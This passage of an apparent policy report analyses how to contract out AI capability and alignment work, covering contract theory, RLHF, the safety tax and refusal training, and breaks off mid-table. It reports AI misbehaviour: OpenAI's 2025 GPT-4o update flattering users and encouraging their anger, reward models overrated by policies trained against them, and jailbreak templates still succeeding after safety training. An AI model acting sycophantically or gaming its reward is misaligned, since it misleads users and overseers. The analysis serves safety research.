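Suppose quality is worth 1 per unit, each effort costs half its square, and *r*σ² is 1 for both measures. When δ is 0.5, a separate builder receives a quality bonus of 0.75 and supplies 0.75 units of effort, while a combined firm receives a bonus of only 0.59 but supplies 0.91 units. The table gives the surplus for this case and for a negative spillover of the same size, excluding the constant part of the running cost.

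| Arrangement | Surplus, δ = 0.5 | Surplus, δ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, each paid on its own result | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Separate firms, builder's pay also depends on running cost | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| One firm does both jobs | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Consortium of two firms that share all risk | 1.24 | 0.35 |

The second arrangement would suit a buyer who wants two contractors but worries that the first will leave problems for the second. Holding back part of the builder's pay until the running cost is known helps, but here it recovers only about a third of what the buyer loses by splitting the jobs. Martimort and Pouyet prove that combining the jobs remains better when the spillover is positive and small.

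The consortium does best in both columns, even when the spillover is negative. Much of its advantage comes from sharing risk, since two firms that split each risk equally together need only half as much compensation for it as one firm would. The calculation assumes that the partners can see each other's effort and coordinate perfectly, and they would gain less if they had to monitor each other.

The case for one contractor is stronger when nobody can measure the quality of the early work. Suppose the government owns the facility and cannot pay for quality. A separate builder then makes no effort, and with δ at 0.5 the surplus is 0.25. A firm that both builds and runs the facility still builds with some care because it will pay part of the running cost, and the surplus is 0.68. The same reasoning could apply to the preparation of training data or scoring code. If careless preparation causes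 safety problems that are expensive to fix, a laboratory that must pay to fix them has a reason to take care, which it would lose if it handed the model to another firm.

A builder that owns the facility, however, already gains from improving it. If those gains are large enough, making it the operator too leads to more building effort than the government would want to pay for. Martimort and Pouyet also warn that when the operator has private information about its costs, the stronger bonuses in a combined contract can bring it extra profit. It then has a reason to lobby officials to believe that the spillover is positive, even if it isn't.

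For an AI model, the spillover from capability work to alignment work may be positive for some parts of a job and negative for others. Checking the scoring code for loopholes should make later alignment work easier, which is a reason to give both tasks to one contractor. Adding a new ability, such as control of a computer, may create more behaviour to test and correct, which is a reason to use separate contractors. A buyer who asks only whether capability work helps or hinders alignment work overall would miss this difference.

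### When contracts leave room for bargaining

The theory of building and operating also has to explain conflicting evidence from Britain. The Audit Commission reported in 2003 that traditionally procured schools were often better than those built under the Private Finance Initiative, in which one consortium builds and runs the school. The National Audit Office found in the same year that the initiative's prisons tended to perform better and cost less. A negative spillover could explain the findings on schools, but Chen and Chiu (2010), in *Public-Private Partnerships*, doubt that a school costs more to run just because it is well built.

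A spillover is different from complementarity, though both can occur together. Building a school better may lower the cost of running it, which is a spillover, and still make further effort in running it more worthwhile, which is complementarity. For example, guards are more valuable at a school with expensive windows because they prevent more costly damage. Guarding and good windows are therefore complements, so under the usual rule, one firm would provide both.

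Chen and Chiu find that complementarity can instead favour separate firms if the parties have to bargain over later improvements. A consortium that installs the better windows will want to supply more guarding. It bears the full cost of the guarding but has to share the benefit with the government, so it has less reason to install the windows. A separate builder can share in the benefit through bargaining without paying for the guards. In prisons, where good design can reduce the number of staff needed, the two kinds of work are closer to substitutes, so a consortium is less deterred from building well.

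This explanation fits both findings, but Chen and Chiu offer it after the fact and don't test it against others. The result also depends on the contract. If the parties can commit in advance to payments based on measured quality and cost, and the contractors dislike risk, complementary tasks should again go to one contractor.

A laboratory that had promised all necessary safety work for a fixed sum could be in the consortium's position. Each gain in capability might make more safety work worthwhile, and the laboratory would have to fund that work itself, so it would have a reason to hold back on capability. A buyer could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on how to pay for the extra safety work, if it could describe that work well enough.

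### When contractors cannot pay penalties

In the models so far, the buyer can charge a contractor for bad results. But a small firm may have nothing to pay with, and an unsafe AI model could do more damage than even a large firm could cover. Economists call this constraint limited liability. It forces the buyer to rely on bonuses for success. A contractor sometimes succeeds without trying, so a bonus large enough to motivate effort also pays the contractor more than its effort costs. Economists call the excess a rent. The buyer wants to keep rents small, and how many contractors it should hire depends on whether the tasks conflict.

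In this literature, two tasks conflict when work on one makes success in the other less likely. A model in Bolton and Dewatripont's textbook *Contract Theory* (2005) covers two tasks done at the same time. Suppose each task succeeds with probability 0.3 without effort, effort adds 0.5, and effort on each task costs the contractor 1. If the tasks are unrelated, a single contractor who is paid only when both succeed will work on both for an expected payment of 2.33. Two contractors with one task each would need separate bonuses, and their expected payments would total 3.20.

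Now suppose that effort on one task also lowers the other's chance of success by 0.2. A single contractor partly undoes its own work, and the expected payment rises to 2.67. Hiring two contractors is now cheaper, at 2.18. If one of them stops working, the other's effort pulls the idle contractor's chance of success down from 0.6 to 0.1, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep each one working. Strong conflict between tasks done at the same time is therefore a reason to hire two contractors.

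*Conflicting tasks and moral hazard* (Hoppe and Kusterer, 2011) tested this in a laboratory experiment with 474 people. Some played a merchant with two products to sell, and others played the sales representatives who could promote them. There were four treatments, because a merchant had either one representative or two, and the products either conflicted or did not. Conflicting products were partial substitutes, so promoting one reduced sales of the other. Hoppe and Kusterer chose the payoffs so that, in theory, a merchant with one representative and conflicting products would settle for promotion of one product, while merchants in the other three treatments would pay for promotion of both.

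Single representatives with competing products promoted both significantly less often than representatives in the other treatments, but many still promoted both, mostly after a generous wage offer. Kusterer reports in a later dissertation that merchants earned more with one representative when there was no conflict, as the theory predicts. With conflict, they should have earned more with two, but they earned slightly more with one. Some single representatives had worked harder than predicted, and merchants with two representatives had offered more in total.

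The experiment supports the claim that people are reluctant to work against themselves. It gives much weaker support for hiring a second contractor, because fairness and generous pay offset much of the problem. It is hard to know whether this would hold for companies, whose managers answer to shareholders.

### When the tasks come one after the other

Much alignment work is done after capability work rather than alongside it, and this can reverse the advice. In *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered*, Schmitz (2012) keeps the assumption of limited liability but puts the two tasks in sequence. The tasks conflict if success in the first makes effort on the second less effective, and they reinforce each other if it makes that effort more effective. Schmitz finds that the buyer should hire one contractor when the tasks conflict and two when they reinforce each other.

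The explanation lies in the rent for the second task. If a contractor succeeds with probability *s* without effort, and effort costs ψ and adds *g* to that probability, the smallest bonus that makes it work is ψ/*g*. After the cost of effort, this leaves an expected rent of

rent = *s*ψ/*g*

The less effective the effort, the larger the rent.

Suppose that *s* is 0.2 and ψ is 1 for both tasks, and that effort adds 0.4 to the probability of success in the first. In the second, effort adds 0.5 if the first failed but only 0.25 if it succeeded, so the tasks conflict. The rent from the second task is then 0.4 after a failure and 0.8 after a success. A contractor who does only the first task needs a bonus of 2.5 to work. One who will do both gets 0.4 more rent from the second task if the first succeeds, so a bonus of 2.1 is enough. The first task succeeds with probability 0.6, so the smaller bonus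 saves the buyer 0.24 on average and lowers its total expected payment from 3.14 with two contractors to 2.90 with one.

Two contractors become cheaper than one if the tasks reinforce each other, so that effort on the second task adds 0.5 after a success in the first and 0.25 after a failure. One contractor now costs 3.30 and two cost 3.06. A single contractor who expects to be well paid for fixing a failed first task has less reason to prevent the failure. It would lose 0.4 of rent by succeeding in the first task, so the buyer has to pay it extra to offset that loss.

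The result depends on several assumptions. If the buyer can impose penalties, or if success without effort is impossible, there are no rents and the number of contractors makes no difference. The buyer must also want full effort at both stages whatever happens in the first. Finally, the first task's success, rather than the effort put into it, must affect the second task. If the effort itself affects the second task, Schmitz finds in a revised version of the paper, and in the published version, *Job design with conflicting tasks reconsidered* (2013), that the buyer should hire two contractors whenever the tasks conflict.

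An AI buyer might have trouble deciding which case applies. If a more capable model is harder to align because it finds loopholes that a weaker model would miss, the harm comes from success, and Schmitz's first result favours one contractor. If heavy training on badly scored tasks causes the harm, whether or not the model reaches its capability target, the harm comes from effort, which favours two contractors.

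Later work suggests that the result depends even more heavily on the model's assumptions. Pi (2014) lets the outcome of the first task change the cost of the second. If it changes the marginal cost of effort, the recommendation matches Schmitz's. If it changes a fixed cost, and not by too much, conflicting tasks should go to two contractors and reinforcing tasks to one. Pi (2018), in *Another Look at Job Design with Conflicting Tasks*, also reaches different results from Schmitz when the first task's outcome changes the part of the second task's probability of success that doesn't depend on effort. These models are a reason to distrust any simple rule about conflict. But a buyer is unlikely to know its contractors' costs in this much detail, so the models alone are a poor basis for choosing the number of contractors.

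Minimum payments can also discourage a buyer from hiring a second contractor. In *Wage Floors, Imperfect Performance Measures, and Optimal Job Design*, Kragl and Schöttner study a buyer who has only an imperfect joint measure of performance. Hiring two workers is efficient because they can specialise, but if the minimum wage is high enough, the buyer dismisses one of them or leaves some tasks undone. The same could happen with an AI contract if a safety firm needs a large guaranteed fee to keep its specialists.

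### What a buyer needs to find out

A pair of tasks can meet some of the conditions for hiring one contractor and some for hiring two. For example, a laboratory's engineers might do the safety work cheaply, while the buyer has a good test for each task and could pay two firms accurately. The buyer must then judge which effect is larger. In the examples here and in the previous section, the cost interaction and the spillover matter much more than the order of the tasks, so they deserve the most attention.

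| What to find out | Reasons to hire one contractor | Reasons to hire two |
|---|---|---|
| Cost interaction: does doing one task make the other cheaper for the same people? | It does, or the tasks compete only slightly and share one measure. | The tasks compete for the same people's time, and a second firm would remove the competition. |
| Sign of the spillover: does early work lower or raise the cost of later work? | It lowers the cost, especially if nobody can measure how careful the early work was. | It raises the cost, and the firms cannot share risk in a consortium. |
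| Measures: does each task have its own? | There is only a joint result, and the tasks compete weakly (*d* below 0.24 in the example). | Each task has its own measure, and the tasks compete at all. |
| Order of tasks, when penalties are limited | The tasks are simultaneous with little or no conflict, or early success makes later effort less effective. | The tasks are simultaneous and conflict strongly, or early success makes later effort more effective, or early effort itself harms the later task. |
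| Limits on penalties: can the contractors pay for failure? | They cannot, and one bonus for joint success can motivate both tasks, or a second firm would need a large guaranteed fee. | They cannot, and a single contractor would profit from rescuing its own poor early work. |

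## Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is meant to make a model do what people want, but it also makes the model more useful. A laboratory therefore has commercial reasons to do it even when nobody asks for safety. RLHF seems suited to a separate alignment contract because outside firms already supply much of the human judgement it needs, but such a contract would also pay for a more useful model.

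### The steps of RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known early version of training on human preferences in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT, a series of models that follow instructions.

The developer begins by writing guidelines that tell raters what counts as a good answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. This guidance involves choices about values. For example, OpenAI gave priority to helpfulness in the training data, even for potentially harmful requests, but told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

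OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the platform Upwork and the data firm Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers to get a starting model. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

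The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). Training adjusts it to reduce

loss = −average of log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l))

Here *y*_w is the answer the rater preferred, *y*_l is the rejected one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts the difference between their scores into a probability. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer it is 88%. The loss for that pair is 0.13 if the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer and 2.13 if not. Ouyang and colleagues averaged over the pairs for each prompt before averaging over prompts.

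Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The researchers maximised

average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*))] + γ × average of log π(*z*)

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model. The term with β is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the new model is ten times as likely to give an answer as the starting model was, the logarithm is about 2.3 and the answer loses 2.3β points. The last term, with its own weight γ, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text *z*.

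The penalty is necessary because a reward model is reliable only for answers like the ones it learned from. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement was false.

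Developers can also collect new comparisons on the updated model's answers, retrain the reward model and repeat the process. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week, and raters found the resulting models significantly better.

The formula also shows why it would be hard to credit the result to one contractor. If γ is zero and the model can learn any pattern of answers, the maximum is at

π(*y*|*x*) proportional to π₀(*y*|*x*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

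Training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each answer by a factor that depends on the reward and β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. If the starting model gives the good answer 10% of the time, the trained model will give it 45% of the time. If the starting model gives it 1% of the time, the trained model will give it only 7% of the time. Reducing β to 0.25 would raise the figure in the first case from 45% to 86%. A contractor who supplied the comparisons could therefore look competent or incompetent depending on another firm's starting model and a setting the contractor did not choose.

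### What happened to capability

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

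The small model didn't need more knowledge than the large one to be preferred. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, who often wanted a piece of writing or a list of ideas, and GPT-3 had not been trained to treat a prompt as a request. On a test of common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. When researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic answers than GPT-3. Its improved ability to follow instructions made it more useful to customers, but also to people with bad intentions.

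Training also lowered scores on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. This is an example of the safety tax, the loss of capability caused by safety training. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by mixing pretraining data into the reinforcement learning, which is the purpose of the last term in the formula. The model then beat GPT-3 on one of the affected benchmarks, HellaSwag, but still did worse on two reading tests and translation. Increasing β instead did not fully reverse the losses on the reading tests. An outside alignment firm would have needed the laboratory's pretraining data, or similar data, to use the mixing method.

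Bai and colleagues found that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. It lowered the average benchmark scores of small models. For the two largest models, with about 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores when the prompts contained no worked examples and left them about the same when the prompts contained some. It also improved the programming of models that had already received extra training on code. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that simpler alignment methods helped large models more than small ones. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. A laboratory that gave its alignment contractor only a small model to work on, perhaps for secrecy, would run this risk.

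Bai and colleagues also collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. The two can conflict, since an answer that refuses a request may be harmless but useless. Reward models trained on both sets of comparisons learned both qualities, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two sets. Two firms could therefore each collect one dataset, but somebody would have to choose the mix and check the result.

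These results are from 2021 and 2022, and the models tested were far weaker than current ones. The results are good evidence that preference training can make a model both more useful and better aligned, but not that it always does.

### What has replaced human raters

Developers now use many other sources of feedback. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for example, a language model compares answers according to written principles. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this method reduces the work for human raters and was partly meant to correct RLHF models' tendency to avoid harm by being unhelpful. InstructGPT used about 13,000 worked examples, whereas modern systems often use millions, some written by people and some by models, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

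The largest change is the growth of training on tasks with automatic scoring. Barber and Denain describe the process in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, for which they interviewed or corresponded with 18 people in the industry. A developer places the model in an environment, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and gives it a task. A grader then scores the attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or a language model that applies a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer.

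People still have a large role in this training, but they write tasks and criteria more often than they compare two answers. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that people still write most rubrics, although some companies are trying to have models do it. A rubric can require both an accurate calculation and an honest statement of uncertainty, and the person who writes such a rubric is doing capability work and alignment work at once.

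### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends that work against critics who think it sped up dangerous AI. He argues that the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected this to fail eventually, because people can't always judge consequences and a model might behave well until it had a chance to do harm. But the more advanced methods he hoped for also learn from expensive human judgements, so researchers had to make the basic version work before they could study its failures or improve on it.

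Christiano argues that the harm was small because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and other developers would have adopted RLHF as it became more valuable. He adds that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then have been faster once they noticed. In a footnote added later, he guesses that his work at OpenAI in those years, including early language model training, made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

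A reader named Oliver replied to Christiano that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, when few people knew how good language models had become. He expected that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Oliver doubted this because he thought RLHF gave developers finer control, including over the controversial remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots.

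Oliver and Christiano moved closer to agreement on how much investment ChatGPT attracted. Oliver was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to that. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release sped up progress by one to four weeks, while Oliver estimated eight to sixteen. Both sets of figures are guesses. A later commenter cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the commenter considered it unviable as a product. The chatbot's behavior would support Oliver's view if Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but the claim that it had was only an outsider's inference.

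Much of the dispute is about what would have happened if Christiano had done something else. A public buyer only needs to know whether preference training changes how useful the model is. Both sides accept that it does, though they disagree about how much.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, treats this overlap as good news. A negative alignment tax means that making a model more aligned also makes it more capable. The post's main example is RLHF, which every leading laboratory adopted to stay competitive, regardless of its views on safety. In a survey by the same authors, about 65% of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that alignment work and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals.

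One commenter objected that RLHF has this effect only because raters usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. If a developer told raters to ignore harmlessness, the model would probably lose no capability and might gain some, since it would refuse fewer requests. Another commenter pointed out that alignment work could make the average model more useful while a safe version of a very powerful system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. Both objections are sound, and they suggest that the gain in capability justifies training for helpfulness but may not justify training for harmlessness, so a buyer has a reason to specify harmlessness separately.

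The overlap is a spillover and is not evidence of cost complements, but it would still complicate a contract. A capability contractor whose bonus depended on users' ratings would be paid partly for the alignment contractor's work.

### What developers buy and what they keep

Large companies now specialise in supplying human judgement to AI laboratories. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, from investors including the chipmaker Nvidia (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). Its competitor Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to the Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS). These suppliers hire lawyers, doctors and other specialists by the hour.

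Kourabi and Patel report that contractors do much more than choose the better of two answers. They also design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify reward signals and sometimes grade the model's attempts. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. Contracts for environments and tasks often run to six or seven figures per quarter, and exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. So there is a working market for one part of the job, with prices that a public buyer could compare.

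These suppliers are independent of any single laboratory but depend on laboratories as a group. Mercor earned about 91% of its revenue from developers of foundation models in the first half of 2026, according to figures from The Information reported by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026). A buyer who hired such a firm to correct a laboratory's work would be asking it to criticise its main kind of customer. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the firm also hopes to work for Chinese developers.

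Paying raters by the task also creates the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, since speed is easier to measure than care. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist who rated answers for a leading laboratory through a broker. The client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and she went unpaid for tasks that took longer. One anonymous worker's experience can't show how common these conditions are.

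Suppliers often don't know how laboratories use their work. A founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the firm's environments for reinforcement learning and how much for generating examples for models to imitate. The laboratory chooses the training data, combines the rewards from different sources and runs the training.

Developers have good reasons to keep control of these decisions. Their choice of data reveals their plans. Kourabi and Patel say several laboratories mostly stopped buying from Scale AI after Meta absorbed much of the company, because they didn't want Meta to see what they were asking for. Barber and Denain also found that laboratories were bringing more of the data work in-house to avoid suppliers' margins, keep priorities confidential and use their own expertise. The training run has also become too commercially important to hand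 to outsiders. Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI got 18 months of improvements from post-training alone, using the same pretrained model.

It would still be technically possible for another firm to do the training. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announces Mercor's new funding, its chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that companies can start from a capable open model and post-train it with a fraction of the resources needed at the frontier. Foody is selling this service, but the InstructGPT figures are consistent with his claim. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A second firm could therefore take the finished weights of an open model, like the one the European Commission wants, and run its own preference training. That firm would then control both usefulness and alignment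 at that stage, so the buyer would have changed who does the two tasks without separating them.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An OpenAI update in April 2025 shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on the combination of rewards used in training. The company released the update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly afterwards, attributed this behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback.

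OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with its written rules for model behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

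Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.82 to 0.76. If it has 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests it used to decide launches measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users. Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project and had since left OpenAI, said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky (quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*).

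If two contractors had done the work, one might have supplied the main signal and the other the user ratings. Each could have shown that its own part worked, and neither would have been clearly responsible for the flattery. The episode also gives little support for using a single contractor, since one company controlled everything and still chose the measured result over its testers' doubts. An outside party with the power to block the release might have helped, even without doing the training.

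### Which parts could go to a second contractor

The three questions from the start of the report have different answers for different parts of the pipeline.

| Part of the work | Does it also raise capability? | Does it need the training loop? | Can the buyer measure it and credit one party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and rubrics | Yes, when they define a useful answer; less so when they cover only harm | No, but the authors need to see current answers in order to revise them | The text is easy to inspect, but its effect on the model is hard to isolate |
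| Comparisons and tasks | Usually | Only the current model's outputs, or a way to test tasks on it | Partly, through agreement between raters and checks on samples |
| Reward model | Yes | It needs regular fresh comparisons, and often a checkpoint to start from | Partly, through its accuracy on new comparisons |
| Weights given to different rewards | Yes | Yes | No, because the effect depends on all the other rewards |
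| Reinforcement learning run | Yes | Yes | Only as a joint result with the starting model and the rewards |

Accuracy on new comparisons is a useful measure of a reward model, but a buyer shouldn't pay a large bonus for it. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of new raters 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as those of the raters in their training data (72.4%). But a reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers can still give high scores to bad answers that appear only after a language model has been trained against it for a long time, as in Bai and colleagues' experiment with split data.

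The guidelines and comparisons for harmful requests are the easiest part to give to a second contractor. That firm could write the guidelines, hire its own raters and deliver the data without having the model's weights. The laboratory would still decide how much the data counted in training, so the buyer would need the right to see the mix of rewards and to have the model retested whenever the laboratory changed that mix.

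## Robustness and refusal training, and filters around the model

To make models resist misuse, developers train them to refuse harmful or hostile requests and use separate programs, called classifiers, to filter the text going into and out of the model. Refusal training changes the same weights as capability work and can make the model worse at other tasks. Classifiers don't change the weights, so they don't affect the model's goals.

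### Training a model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Robustness training adds requests that hide their purpose, for example inside a story. Adversarial training automates the search for such requests. Its goal is to find the weights θ that minimise

the largest value of *L*(θ, *a*) over all attacks *a*

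where *L* measures how much harmful help the attack *a* gets out of the model. The developer alternates between finding attacks that work and training against them. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the computing cost of this prohibitive. They also point out that training on refusals mostly suppresses a dangerous ability without removing it, so a more skilled attacker may still be able to use it.

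A buyer who pays for robustness must choose between paying for average and worst-case performance. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to refuse harmful requests. They then tested it with human-written attack templates on 159 harmful behaviours. The templates succeeded 0.7% of the time on average, down from 31.5% before the training. But for 61.6% of the behaviours, at least one template still worked, and an attacker needs only one. A firm paid on the average would still have earned almost its full bonus.

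### What the safety tax measures

To measure the safety tax, researchers run the same capability tests before and after safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

tax = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ))

where θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after safety training and *J* is the average score on reasoning tasks. If the average falls from 70 to 62, the tax is 8 points. If it rises, the tax is zero. Because *J* is an average, a gain in mathematics can hide a loss in programming.

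Most of the recent measurements are of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In the 2025 paper *Safety Tax*, Tiansheng Huang and colleagues described the tax in these models and released a dataset called DirectRefusal. It contains about 1,000 examples that replace the usual reasoning with a short, fixed statement that the model should not answer.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how severely safety training can reduce reasoning ability. Fine-tuning s1.1-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the safety dataset DirectRefusal raised its average rate of safe answers on three tests from 38.3% to 99.5%. But its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%, and its score on one set of mathematics problems fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. Two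 other safety datasets of about the same size reduced the reasoning average to 40.7% and 21.1%.

### Why safety training can damage reasoning

Xie and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from training on text that the model would not itself produce. Other models or people usually write the examples, and a model trained to imitate them may drift away from its own way of writing, including how it works through a mathematics problem. To test this, they had s1.1-7B reword the DirectRefusal examples before training. They kept the original example if the rewording ran on without end or commented on the instructions. Training on the reworded examples gave a reasoning average of 48.7%, compared with 18.5% for the originals, and 96.3% of answers were still safe.

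They also fixed the number of examples at 600 and increased the share that was reworded from none to all. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. In another experiment, they increased the number of original examples to as many as 600, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. The 29.0% and 16.4% figures appear to come from the same set-up, 600 original examples with none reworded, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

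Another approach is to have the model write its own safety examples. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told a model that a prompt was harmful and should be refused, recorded its reasoning and answer, and kept the responses that a separate safety classifier accepted. They collected answers to harmless prompts in the same way, without the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on both sets. For Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful answers on one test fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while the average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. In a separate test, they trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on examples from a similar-sized model of another family, and its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points.

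Lee and colleagues explain the idea with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let *p* be the model's own distribution of responses to a prompt, and α the probability that the classifier accepts one. Let *p*⁺ be the distribution of accepted responses, so that *p* = α*p*⁺ for each of them. For any set of training responses *r* that the classifier accepts in full,

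KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺)

If the classifier accepts 20% of the model's responses, the first term of the divergence is about 1.6, whichever examples are chosen. The second term is zero only if the examples have the same distribution as the model's own accepted responses. Examples from another model increase it, and so does the instruction to refuse, though the researchers give conditions under which the instruction adds less. They caution that the divergence doesn't determine how well the trained model will reason.

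Fu and colleagues argue that training on fixed examples does some damage even if the model wrote them, because the examples stay the same while the model's weights change. Ordinary fine-tuning also corrects every word of a response equally, although the decision to refuse mostly happens at the beginning. When the researchers compared a small model with a copy given a safety instruction, the two differed most within the first ten tokens.

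Their method, on-policy self-distillation, has the model write a new answer to each prompt during training. A frozen copy of the model, given the safety instruction, supplies probabilities for each next token, and training moves the model's own probabilities towards them. Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this gave better safety and an average reasoning score 3.0 points higher than training on fixed self-written examples. However, it can be slow. When Lee and colleagues tried a similar method on the smallest Qwen3 model, it took 37 hours, compared with about 3 for their own.

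Sun and colleagues deal with the conflict inside each training step. Suppose that a batch of safety examples requires an adjustment *s* to the weights and a batch of reasoning problems requires an adjustment *r*. If the two point in opposing directions, so that their inner product *s*·*r* is negative, the method removes the opposing part of *s*:

corrected *s* = *s* − (min(0, *s*·*r*) / |*r*|²) *r*

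In a model with only two weights, if *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 2), the corrected adjustment is (0, 2). The safety training still changes the second weight but no longer moves the first in the opposite direction to *r*. The correction protects reasoning only approximately, for small steps, and only on problems like those in the batch.

On a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, the method raised the safety average from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the reasoning average fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward reduced the reasoning average to 61.8%. The paper claims that the method eliminates the tax, but the score on one programming test still fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

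### How large the tax is

The table shows these results alongside some from *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026). SafeChain is a set of 40,000 examples written by a larger DeepSeek model. Each study chose its own tests, so only the before and after scores within a row are comparable.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Reasoning before (%) | Reasoning after (%) |
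|---|---|---|---|---|
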